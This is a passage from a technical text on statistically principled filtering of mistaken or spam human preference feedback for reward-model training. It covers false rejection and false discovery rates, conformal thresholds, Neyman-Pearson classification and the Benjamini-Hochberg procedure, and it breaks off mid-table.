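Some filters remove annotators rather than individual judgements. To measure these filters' errors, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) needed data that still included the spammers' answers. Of the 22 data sets they considered in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, two were suitable. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and the data set's creators had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk (MTurk) answered 16 questions about their experience of the work, and its creators had identified 40 of the workers as spammers. Those verdicts drew on the workers' answers, metadata and attention checks, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that some may be wrong.

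They compared three ways of scoring annotators. MACE estimates how often a person gives the correct answer instead of spamming. CrowdTruth measures agreement with other annotators and adjusts for ambiguous items. The third method averages a person's Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, with each other annotator. They then removed increasing numbers of the lowest-scoring annotators and compared the results with random removal.

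A filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of the DICES-350 annotators and 81% of the survey workers correctly, because those are the shares who were not spammers. Removing a spammer raises this figure by as much as removing an honest person lowers it, so a filter is more accurate than removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the survey, at least half of the workers each method removed were honest, however many it removed, so no method was more accurate than removing nobody.

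The results for DICES-350 were better. MACE and the kappa method beat removing no one as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2 to 4%, or about three to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing no one. When more than about 5% of annotators were removed, all the methods also pushed the average ratings away from those of the honest annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed many majority verdicts on harm, but they did not measure how many of the removed people had answered carelessly.

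The methods struggled partly because they are designed to catch erratic spammers. Most of the real spammers were hard to tell apart from honest annotators, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated spammers who answered at random, all three methods detected them well. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and the kappa method did worse than removing nobody, because these spammers agreed with other annotators fairly often. MACE caught all of them in DICES-350 but failed on the survey. Researchers who test a preference filter by flipping choices at random may likewise overestimate how well it will detect real carelessness.

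If the interface shuffles the responses in a comparison, agreement scores can expose a lazy annotator who always clicks the left one, because those choices are random with respect to quality. But one who always picks the longer response without reading either may agree with careful annotators often enough to pass.

### How the results compare

| Study | Filter and data | Flags that were wrong | Mistakes found | What served as truth |
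|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | In-context Shapley scores, HH-RLHF test split | About 68% | About 9% | One language model |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Confident learning, ten test sets | 49% on average | Not measured | Five crowd workers per item |
| Larson and Leach | Confident learning, scanned documents | 43–60% | 10.5–22.8% | Human review of every label |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Three annotator filters, MTurk survey | At least 50% | Varies with the number removed | The researchers' own spam checks |

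In every row, roughly half or more of the flags were wrong, even though some filters did much better than chance. Confident learning's flags on the scanned documents were right three to five times as often as random flags would have been. Part of the reason for the errors is that nobody chose the cut-offs to limit wrong rejections. Song and colleagues flagged a fixed share of the data, Fleisig and colleagues removed a fixed number of people, and confident learning used the model's average confidence as its cut-off. In each case, the error rate was unknown until someone checked the flags.

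The figures for images and documents may not carry over to preferences. RVL-CDIP reviewers could compare a page with a written description of an invoice, and they agreed well, but the arbitrators for HH-RLHF had a kappa of at most about 0.3. Some of the flags counted as wrong in the first row may therefore be the arbitrator's errors, and choices that come down to taste may have no correct verdict.

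## Choosing which error rate to bound

When Song and colleagues audited the HH-RLHF test split, their filter flagged about 4.4% of the sound comparisons, yet about 68% of its flags were wrong. Both percentages count the sound comparisons that were wrongly flagged, but the first divides them by all sound comparisons and the second by all flagged ones, so one can be small while the other is large. A developer who promises to keep "the error rate" below 5% therefore has to specify which rate they mean.

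### Definitions

Suppose a batch contains $m_0$ genuine items. The filter rejects $R$ items altogether, and $V$ of these are genuine. The false discovery proportion divides the false rejections by all the rejections, not by all the genuine items as the false rejection rate does:

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{V}{m_0} \qquad\qquad \text{false discovery proportion} = \frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}$$

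The maximum prevents division by zero, so the proportion is zero when the filter rejects nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this proportion, or roughly its average over many batches of the same kind. The word "discovery" comes from research, where rejecting a null hypothesis usually means finding something.

A 10% limit on an expected value such as the FDR allows more than 10% of the rejections in some batches to be wrong, as long as the average across batches is no more than 10%. A high-probability bound applies to the batch at hand, and might be that, with 95% confidence, no more than 20% of its rejections are wrong. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) constructs bounds of this kind.

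A stricter option is to limit the familywise error rate, the probability that the filter makes any false rejection at all:

$$\text{familywise error rate} = P(V \geq 1)$$

Bounding the chance of even one false rejection is rarely practical for training data. A filter that wrongly rejects 5% of genuine items has a 99.4% chance of rejecting at least one of 100 such items, if its errors are independent. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Conformal methods rank each new score against the scores in a calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that they can't do much better than the Bonferroni correction when the calibration set is large.

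For 100,000 comparisons and a familywise limit of 5%, the Bonferroni correction allows a rejection only if the p-value is at most one in two million. Ranking a comparison against *n* verified comparisons can't give a p-value below 1/(*n* + 1), so the developer would need about two million verified comparisons before the filter could reject anything. Collecting that many might be worthwhile if a single false rejection were a disaster, but losing one comparison out of 100,000 seldom matters.

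### How the share of mistakes changes the result

Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 comparisons are mistaken, and a filter rejects 60% of the mistaken ones and 5% of the genuine ones. It rejects 12,000 mistaken comparisons and 4,000 genuine ones, so 25% of its 16,000 rejections are wrong. If only 5,000 comparisons are mistaken, the filter's false rejection rate is still 5%, but it rejects 3,000 mistaken comparisons and 4,750 genuine ones, so 61% of its 7,750 rejections are wrong.

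| Mistaken comparisons out of 100,000 | Mistaken ones rejected | Genuine ones rejected | False rejection rate | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 4,950 | 5% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 5% | 61% |
| 20,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 5% | 25% |
| 40,000 | 24,000 | 3,000 | 5% | 11% |

An identity links the two rates. If π is the share of all items that are mistaken, then

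$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{false discovery proportion}}{1 - \text{false discovery proportion}} \times \text{catch rate}$$

With 20,000 mistakes, the formula gives (0.2/0.8) × (0.25/0.75) × 0.6 = 0.05, as it should. Chouldechova (2017) derived it in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* for software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but it holds for any yes-or-no classifier. A developer who fixes the false rejection rate and the catch rate cannot also choose the false discovery proportion, which then depends only on how many mistakes the data contain.

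Real filters don't have a constant false rejection rate, because more mistakes in the training data make the filter itself worse. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, deliberately corrupted the labels on satellite observations of different types of land. Their consensus filter discarded an observation only if three different classifiers all disagreed with its label. When 3.5% of the labels were corrupt, the filter discarded 6% of the good ones, and 65% of its rejections were wrong. When 29% were corrupt, it discarded 10% of the good labels, but only 42% of its rejections were wrong. By one measure the filter had become worse, and by the other it had become better. (Brodley and Friedl counted only the labels they had corrupted as wrong, so errors in the original data may have inflated both rates.)

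A filter with a low FDR can also discard much of the genuine feedback if it rejects a large part of the data. Suppose a wave of automated voting on a public website leaves 60,000 of 100,000 comparisons mistaken. A filter that rejects 54,000 of these and 6,000 genuine comparisons has a false discovery proportion of only 10%, but discards 15% of the genuine feedback.

Yu and colleagues report a similar case with images. They replaced 60% of the labels in part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with randomly chosen wrong ones. Of the labels that the existing method SimiFeat-V rejected, only 12% were correct, but by the identity these were about 19% of all the correct labels. In the same test, 40% of the labels that confident learning rejected were correct. That is the same share as among all the labels, so rejecting labels at random would have done equally well.

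This problem is much smaller when most of the feedback is genuine. If 20% of the items are mistaken and 10% of the rejections are wrong, the identity implies a false rejection rate below 3%, even for a filter that catches every mistake.

Developers seldom know what share of feedback is mistaken. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates this share for five preference data sets by running Cleanlab, software that implements confident learning. The estimates run from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, to 48% for SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit. These figures are the shares of labels that Cleanlab flagged, which have not been verified as errors.

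For HH-RLHF the estimate is 39%, with each response counted as a separate item. But when Song and colleagues used Gemini to check random comparisons from the training split, it flagged only 14.9%. The filter in the table would have a false discovery proportion of 12% if the 39% estimate were correct, and 32% if the 14.9% estimate were.

### Reasons to limit each rate

A limit on the false rejection rate protects annotators. If the limit is 5%, the filter will discard at most one in twenty genuine comparisons on average, however carelessly other people answer. A limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) doesn't protect them in this way, because each correct rejection allows more wrong ones. Suppose a filter catches 60% of mistakes and exactly 10% of its rejections are wrong. If a batch of 100,000 comparisons contains 20,000 mistakes, the filter discards 1.7% of the genuine comparisons. If it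 contains 40,000, the filter discards 4.4%, so careful annotators lose more of their work because others made more mistakes.

Bounding the false rejection rate also limits how much coverage of different subjects and opinions the data loses, but only on average. A filter can keep the rate within 5% overall and still discard most of the genuine comparisons on a rare topic. Song and colleagues guarded against this separately by exempting the most isolated 1.5% of prompts from deletion. Such prompts have no close neighbours for their comparisons to contradict, so a suspicious score may only reflect an unusual subject.

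Bounding the false rejection rate also has a practical advantage, because a developer can set the threshold using only verified genuine feedback, without knowing how common mistakes are or what they look like.

The FDR measures how far a rejection can be trusted. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) describes the proportion of positive verdicts that are right, which is one minus the false discovery proportion, as capturing how much meaning a positive verdict carries. This matters most when a rejection does more than remove a row of data. If a company withholds pay for rejected comparisons, a false discovery proportion of 61% means that 61% of the comparisons it didn't pay for were sound.

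It also matters if the pipeline flips rejected choices instead of deleting them. Flipping every rejected choice reduces the number of mistakes from 20,000 to 12,000 in one batch but increases it from 5,000 to 6,750 in the other.

An FDR limit also works better on very clean data. A filter with a false rejection rate of 5% discards about 5,000 comparisons from a batch of 100,000 that contains no mistakes. Under a 5% FDR limit, the filter would have to leave such a batch untouched at least 95% of the time, because any rejection would make the false discovery proportion 100%. Procedures that limit the FDR, such as Benjamini-Hochberg, do this by setting the rejection threshold from all the p-values in the batch.

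COMPAS is software that rates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right, because ProPublica compared the equivalent of false rejection rates and Northpointe the equivalent of false discovery proportions.

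In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differ, the identity implies that ratings equally reliable for both groups must have different false positive rates, false negative rates or both for the two groups. The same conflict would arise in a preference filter if one group of annotators made more mistakes than another.

A developer can limit both rates by using the stricter of the two thresholds. Neither limit caps the number of mistakes that stay in the data. In the batch with 20,000 mistakes, 8,000 of the 84,000 accepted comparisons are mistaken.

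### Setting the level from costs

Nothing in the statistics makes 5% the right limit. One way to choose a level is to compare the harm of losing a genuine item with the harm of keeping a mistaken one. Let *a* be the cost of losing a genuine item, *b* the cost of keeping a mistaken one, and *q* the probability that a particular item is genuine. Rejecting the item costs *qa* on average, and keeping it costs (1 − *q*)*b*. Rejection is therefore the better choice when

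$$q < \frac{b}{a+b} = \frac{1}{1 + a/b}$$

Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, call the value on the right the break-even tolerance. If the two errors are equally harmful, the filter should reject any comparison that is more likely mistaken than genuine. If rejecting a genuine comparison is four times as harmful as keeping a mistaken one, the filter should reject only comparisons with less than a 20% chance of being genuine. A tolerance of 5% suits someone who would give up at most one genuine comparison to remove 19 mistaken ones.

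The tolerance applies to each item separately, but the FDR is an average over all rejections. The probability *q* for a single item is called its local false discovery rate, and it is usually highest for the items that barely qualify for rejection. When Soloff and colleagues repeated some classic simulations of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with an FDR limit of 5%, the last item the procedure rejected was a false discovery more than 30% of the time in some settings.

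Suppose that only 25% of the filter's 16,000 rejections are genuine, but that 1,200 of the 2,000 borderline rejections are. If rejecting a genuine comparison does as much harm as keeping a mistaken one, the developer should make the threshold for rejection stricter, because rejecting the borderline items loses 1,200 genuine comparisons to remove 800 mistakes. This is true even though rejecting the full set does less harm than keeping it.

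For the same reason, an FDR limit should be lower than the break-even tolerance. If the tolerance is 10% and exactly 10% of the rejections are wrong, the filter does no better than keeping everything. How much lower the limit should be depends on how clearly the mistakes stand out, which the developer usually doesn't know.

The same rule can be written as a threshold on the evidence. Let *L* be how many times more common a given suspicion score is among mistaken items than among genuine ones. According to *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), the rule with the lowest expected cost is to reject when

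$$L > \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, *L* must exceed 4 to justify rejecting a comparison when 20% of comparisons are mistaken, and 19 when 5% are. A developer who minimises the expected harm from errors will therefore set a stricter threshold for cleaner data, whereas a fixed limit on the false rejection rate gives the same threshold in both cases.

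### Estimating the costs

A reasonable starting assumption is that rejecting genuine feedback and keeping mistaken feedback do equal harm. If many annotators vote on interchangeable pairs, each error reduces the better response's lead by one vote. Whether one error does more harm in practice depends on the kind of mistake, the amount of data and how unusual the rejected feedback is.

Random mistakes seem to do only moderate harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on data in which half of the labels were random, though some of those were presumably correct by chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% without the noise to 75.7% with it. Accuracy dropped little on the safety questions and more on reasoning and the harder chat questions, so the harm from random mistakes depends on the task.

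*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons in which noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. The results still followed the predicted scaling trend, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. The simulation drew its labels from a Bradley-Terry model, which produces most of its reversals where the two responses are nearly equal. Human annotators can also get obvious comparisons wrong, for example by misreading the prompt, and if many of them share a misconception, more data will not average out the resulting errors.

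When data are plentiful, losing some of the genuine items may also be cheap. Besides their consensus filter, Brodley and Friedl tested a majority filter, which discarded an observation if at least two of the three classifiers disagreed with its label. With 14% of the land labels corrupt, the results were:

| Filter | Good labels lost | Corrupt labels kept | Accuracy of a classifier trained on the rest |
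|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Consensus | 7% | 42% | 82.8% |
| Majority | 20% | 18% | 85.0% |

The majority filter threw away almost three times as many good labels but produced the better classifier. Brodley and Friedl concluded that keeping bad data does more harm than losing good data when data is plentiful, but they warned against discarding exceptions to a general rule.

The HH-RLHF training experiment supports the same conclusion. When Song and colleagues deleted nearly everything their filter had flagged, they lost only about 3.6% of the sound comparisons in the training split, and the trained model's accuracy still rose slightly. However, average accuracy is a poor measure of a rare comparison's value, because losing the only examples of an unusual request barely changes the average.

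Because costs are hard to estimate, many statisticians prefer to limit an error rate directly. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) notes that the goal is often to limit the more severe error rather than to minimise the total cost. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that costs can be harder to choose and interpret than an upper limit on an error rate.

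Criminal justice illustrates the difficulty. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly rating someone high-risk. Under the break-even rule, a ratio of 2.6 would justify a high-risk rating for anyone with at least a 28% chance of reoffending, while a ratio of 15 would lower that threshold to 6%.

A developer who prefers a fixed limit can still work out what it implies about the relative harm of the two errors. If the batch contains 20,000 mistakes, a filter with a 5% false rejection rate discards 4,000 genuine comparisons and 12,000 mistaken ones. It does more good than harm only if losing a genuine comparison is less than three times as harmful as keeping a mistaken one. If the batch contains 5,000 mistakes, the filter discards 4,750 genuine comparisons and 3,000 mistaken ones, so losing a genuine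 comparison would have to be less than 0.63 times as harmful. A developer who considers the two errors equally harmful should use this filter on the first batch, but should use a stricter threshold or no filter on the second.

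## Setting a threshold that limits how much genuine feedback is lost

A developer who has chosen a limit on the false rejection rate, such as 5%, can set the threshold using only a sorted list of scores from verified genuine feedback, even if the filter is poor. The method comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s to provide error guarantees for the output of any predictive model.

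### The procedure

Suppose that low scores are suspicious, as when the score is the probability a reward model gives to the response the annotator chose. The developer then takes these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the incoming feedback, have reviewers check it against the written definition, and keep the genuine items as the calibration set. If 20% of the feedback is mistaken, reviewers must check about 1,250 comparisons to find 999 genuine ones.
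2. Score the calibration set with a filter that never trained on it.
3. Sort the *n* calibration scores from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply the limit by *n* + 1 and round down to a whole number, *k*. With 999 items and a limit of 5%, *k* is 50.
5. Reject every incoming item that scores below the *k*th lowest calibration score.

The second step matters because a reward model learns to give higher scores to the comparisons it trains on, so the filter should train on neither the calibration set nor the incoming feedback. If it trained on the calibration set, it would score those items higher than equally genuine new ones. The threshold would then be too high, and the filter would reject more than 5% of the genuine feedback. Training on the incoming feedback instead would inflate the scores of the mistakes in it, and the filter would accept many of them.

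Some mistakes will get past the reviewers and into the calibration set. They usually have low scores, so they tend to lower the threshold and make the filter more cautious about rejecting feedback. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, found that conformal methods usually err on the cautious side when calibration labels are noisy, though not in adversarial cases.

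The same rule can be written with a conformal p-value, which Bates and colleagues define as

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at or below the item's score}}{n + 1}$$

The filter rejects an item if *p* is at most 0.05. With 999 calibration items, it rejects an item when at most 49 calibration scores are at or below the item's own, because 49 such scores give a p-value of 0.05 and 50 give 0.051.

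### Why ranking is enough

The guarantee assumes that a new genuine item and the calibration items are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but feedback from a new group of annotators or on a new kind of prompt may not be exchangeable with the calibration items.

If a new genuine item is ranked by score with the 999 calibration items and no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes it equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 positions. It therefore has a 50 in 1,000 chance of being among the 50 lowest. The filter rejects the item when it scores below the 50th lowest calibration score, which happens exactly when it is among those 50. The expected false rejection rate is therefore 5% for any filter and any distribution of scores.

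The "+1" counts the new item's own place in the ranking. Without it, an item that scored below the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, and the filter would reject it however strict the limit, even though a genuine item scores that low once in every *n* + 1 draws. With 20 calibration items and a 5% limit, a filter without the "+1" would reject 9.5% of genuine items, those that ranked lowest or second lowest of the 21. With the "+1", a filter with a 5% limit needs at least 19 calibration items before it can reject anything.

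Tied scores don't break the guarantee, but they can stop the filter from rejecting anything. Suppose a language-model judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and 8% of the calibration items score 1. No incoming item can then have a p-value below 0.08, so a filter with a 5% limit rejects nothing. Averaging several judgements of each item would spread the scores out and reduce the number of ties.

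### Average validity and one particular calibration set

The 5% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but a developer verifies one set and may use it for months. Bates and colleagues compare this to many researchers who each have their own reference data. A guarantee that holds on average across them may not satisfy a particular researcher, because some will have drawn unlucky data.

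A calibration set can, by chance, contain too few low-scoring genuine items, which makes the threshold too high. The same threshold applies to every incoming item, so filtering a larger batch doesn't average out the error.

If the scores are continuous and the items independent, the actual false rejection rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. When the threshold is the 50th lowest of 999 scores, this is Beta(50, 950), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The actual rate exceeds 5% for about 48% of calibration sets and 6% for about 8%. In a batch with 80,000 genuine comparisons, a 6% rate would reject 4,800 of them, compared with 4,000 at 5%.

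A developer who wants confidence about one particular set needs a lower threshold. The true rate exceeds 5% exactly when fewer than *k* calibration items come from the lowest-scoring 5% of all genuine feedback. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, so

$$P(\text{true rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

where α is the limit. With 999 items and a 5% limit, this probability is 6.1% for the 40th lowest score and 4.4% for the 39th. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, the developer should use the 39th lowest, which brings the average rate down to 3.9%.

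The lowest calibration score is the most cautious threshold that still rejects anything. It rejects more than 5% of genuine feedback if none of the *n* calibration items comes from the lowest-scoring 5%. The probability of this is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is 5.1% with 58 items and 4.8% with 59, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 verified items. The table shows what a developer gains by verifying more.

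| Verified genuine items | Threshold for 5% on average | Chance that the true rate then exceeds 6% | Threshold for 95% confidence of at most 5% | Average rate with the confident threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3rd lowest | 30% | Lowest | 1.7% |
| 199 | 10th lowest | 24% | 5th lowest | 2.5% |
| 999 | 50th lowest | 8% | 39th lowest | 3.9% |
| 9,999 | 500th lowest | Under 0.01% | 464th lowest | 4.6% |

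*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration items for most purposes. With a 10% limit, that many items typically keep the true error rate between 8% and 12%. Stricter limits need more calibration items because fewer of the items fall near the threshold. A 1% limit would need about 5,200 items to match the relative precision that 999 items give at a 5% limit.

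These thresholds assume that the developer fixes the limit before looking at the scores. A developer who wants to choose it after seeing the scores needs a bound that holds for every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues provide one by adjusting the p-values upwards. With 1,000 calibration items and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The developer can also pass the adjusted p-values to a procedure such as Benjamini-Hochberg, which limits the share of rejections that are wrong.

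### Neyman-Pearson classification

The binomial rule behind the 39th lowest score comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, a method for missing as few mistakes as possible while keeping the false rejection rate under a limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned it into a procedure that works with any scoring method. The developer supplies the limit, a confidence level, and verified examples of genuine and mistaken feedback. The algorithm trains the scorer on half of the genuine examples and all of the mistaken ones, then uses the remaining genuine examples to set the threshold.

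They also tested the obvious alternative of picking the threshold that wrongly rejects at most 5% of the genuine items in the data at hand. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 observations each, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which estimates the error on each fifth of the data in turn, did no better. The binomial rule met the limit in at least 95% of the data sets, as intended.

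Neyman-Pearson classification suits a pipeline that will rely on one calibration set for a long time, but it needs independent items, which is a stronger requirement than exchangeability. If ten annotators supplied all 999 calibration comparisons, one unusual annotator could shift many scores together, and the true rate would vary more than the Beta distribution predicts.

Some pipelines sort feedback into more than two categories. *HNPclassifier* (2026) describes software for classes ranked by priority, each with its own error limit and confidence level. Feedback could be ranked as genuine, contested or mistaken, in that order. One limit would then restrict how often the filter treats genuine items as contested or mistaken, and another would restrict how often it treats contested items as mistaken.

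### Weighting some losses more heavily

A false rejection rate counts every lost comparison equally, although losing a rare judgement about safety may do more harm than losing one of thousands about tone. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the count with a loss that the developer defines. The loss needs a maximum value, *B*, and must never rise as the filter becomes more lenient. The method picks the highest threshold *t* that satisfies

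$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + B}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

where $L_i(t)$ is the loss on calibration item *i* when the threshold is *t*. The expected loss on the next genuine item is then at most α. Adding *B* does the work of the "+1", because it assumes the worst possible loss on the new item. If the loss is 1 for a rejected item and 0 for a kept one, the method gives the 50th lowest score again.

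Suppose a developer assigns a loss of 5 to each rejected safety comparison and 1 to any other rejected comparison, and limits the average loss to 0.05. With 999 calibration items, the total calibration loss plus 5 can be at most 50, so the total loss can be at most 45. The filter would reach that limit by rejecting 45 ordinary comparisons, 9 safety comparisons, or 20 ordinary and 5 safety ones.

The heavier weight increases the penalty for losing safety comparisons but doesn't limit their false rejection rate. If 100 of the 999 calibration items are about safety, rejecting 9 of them loses 9% of that group. A developer who wants a separate limit for safety can calculate a threshold for each limit and use the lowest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this keeps every expected loss within its limit.

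Very large weights require a larger calibration set. If losing a safety comparison had a weight of 50, a filter with 999 calibration items could reject only items that scored below all of them, and with any heavier weight it could reject nothing.

A loss can also be a fraction, such as the share of an annotator's genuine comparisons that the filter rejects. The calibration set would then consist of annotators, and the annotators, rather than individual comparisons, would have to be exchangeable. That assumption is easier to defend when one person's choices resemble each other, but this approach needs many people. Skywork AI's project had fewer than 20 annotators. With 19 of them in the calibration set and a 5% limit, the filter could not reject any of their genuine comparisons.

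The paper tests a similar loss on medical images: the share of each gut polyp's pixels that a model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. Its standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits went over 10%, which the guarantee allows because it limits only the average. Conformal risk control is therefore a good choice when losses differ in severity and a limit on the average is enough.

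This method doesn't directly limit the false discovery proportion, the share of rejections that are wrong, because that share can rise as the filter becomes more lenient. If a filter rejects ten items and one is genuine, the proportion is 10%. If a lower threshold rejects only two items, including the same genuine one, the proportion is 50%. When a loss can rise in this way, its expected value can be close to the maximum, whatever limit the developer set.

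One fix is to replace each item's loss with the largest loss it would have at the current threshold or any lower one. This restores the guarantee, but the filter may reject very little. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss. That gives a lower risk estimate, but the original paper proved a guarantee for it only as the calibration set grows without limit.

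*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead loosens the guarantee according to how unstable the method is. For example, a model might answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, with a limit on the share of those answers that are wrong. The allowance for instability depends on how far the threshold can move when one calibration item is removed. Angelopoulos expects this to be small in practice if the model's confidence ranks its answers reasonably well.

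### Testing several settings at once

Many filters have more than one setting. For example, a developer might reject a comparison only if the reward model gives the annotator's choice a low probability and the annotator answered very quickly. If the developer tries many combinations of settings on the calibration set and keeps the one that looks best, the error limit is no longer guaranteed, because some combinations will look safe by luck.

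*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests each combination against the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above the limit, and approves the combination if the null is rejected. The developer supplies a list of combinations, one or more error rates with their limits, and a confidence level. With that confidence, every approved combination meets all the limits. The developer may then choose whichever approved combination catches the most mistakes, even if the choice is based on the same data.

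For a false rejection limit, the p-value is the binomial probability of rejecting that few calibration items or fewer if the true rate equaled the limit. With a 5% limit and 999 calibration items, a combination that rejects 38 items has a p-value of 0.044 and passes at 95% confidence, while one that rejects 39 has a p-value of 0.061 and fails. For a single threshold, this test agrees with setting the threshold at the 39th lowest score, which has 38 calibration items below it.

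Testing more combinations makes each one harder to approve. Ten possible values for each of the two settings give 100 combinations, so the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0005 to approve any one of them. A combination therefore passes only if it rejects at most 28 of the 999 calibration items.

The developer can avoid this penalty by ordering the combinations before seeing the calibration data, usually starting with those least likely to break the limit. The developer then tests them in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. This works well if the order is good, but an early failure ends the search even if later combinations would have passed.

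One of the paper's experiments is close to the feedback problem. It set a 5% limit on how often a filter could wrongly reject ordinary images from CIFAR-10, and also limited a second error on the images the filter kept. With 8,000 calibration images, the filter met both limits about as often as the chosen 90% confidence level required. It also flagged more than 99% of ImageNet images as coming from outside CIFAR-10. Annotators' mistakes would be much harder to catch, because a mistaken choice between two responses can look just like a genuine one.

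Learn-then-Test is the most flexible of these methods because it handles several settings, several limits, and losses that can rise as the filter becomes more lenient, such as the share of rejections that are wrong. Like Neyman-Pearson classification, it assumes independent calibration items. For a filter with one score and one false-rejection limit, the binomial rule is simpler and gives nearly the same threshold.

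### Why the bound says nothing about the catch rate

None of these methods guarantees that the filter will catch any particular share of the mistakes. A filter that assigned scores at random would still keep its false rejection rate at 5%, but it would catch only 5% of the mistakes. In a batch of 80,000 genuine and 20,000 mistaken comparisons, it would reject about 4,000 genuine ones and 1,000 mistaken ones, and 20% of the remaining data would still be mistaken. A filter that reproduced the annotators' misconceptions could do even worse, because it would give their mistakes high scores.

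The catch rate depends on how well the score separates mistaken items from genuine ones. In the simulation by Tong and colleagues, both kinds of item had normally distributed scores, with means two standard deviations apart. A threshold with a false rejection rate of exactly 5% would catch 64% of the mistakes, but only 26% if the means were one standard deviation apart. Requiring more confidence that the limit holds also lowers the catch rate. With the wider separation, moving the threshold from the 50th to the 39th lowest of 999 scores would reduce the catch rate from about 64% to 59%.

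Catch rates vary even more on real data. Bates and colleagues applied one outlier detector to seven data sets, with 10% outliers in each test and a 20% limit on the false discovery rate. On average, it caught 98% of the outliers in the Shuttle data set, 68% in records of credit card fraud, 18% in mammography data and almost none in the ALOI data set. Using the adjusted p-values, which hold for a particular calibration set, made no practical difference for Shuttle but cut the catch rate for handwritten digits from 42% to 10%. These tests limited a different error rate, but they show that catch rates can vary widely under the same error limit.

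In their textbook on conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. A developer can compare scores using the mistaken items that reviewers find while building the calibration set. If reviewers check 1,250 comparisons and find 250 mistaken, the developer sets the threshold with the other 1,000 and can use the 250 to estimate a catch rate of around 60% to within about 6 percentage points. If the filter catches about 5% of the mistaken items while rejecting 5% of genuine feedback, it does no better than deleting comparisons at random.

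## Limiting the share of rejections that are wrong

A fixed limit on the false rejection rate leaves a larger share of the rejections wrong when a batch contains fewer mistakes. To limit that share, the filter needs a threshold that changes with the batch. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, computes this threshold from the p-values alone, so it does not require the number of mistakes in the batch.

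### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The developer chooses a level, which is the highest acceptable false discovery rate (FDR), and then takes these steps with a batch of *m* items:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Give each rank a limit, equal to the rank times the level divided by *m*.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Reject the item at that rank and every item ranked before it.

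With ten items and a level of 10%, the limits rise in steps of 0.01:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.07 | No |
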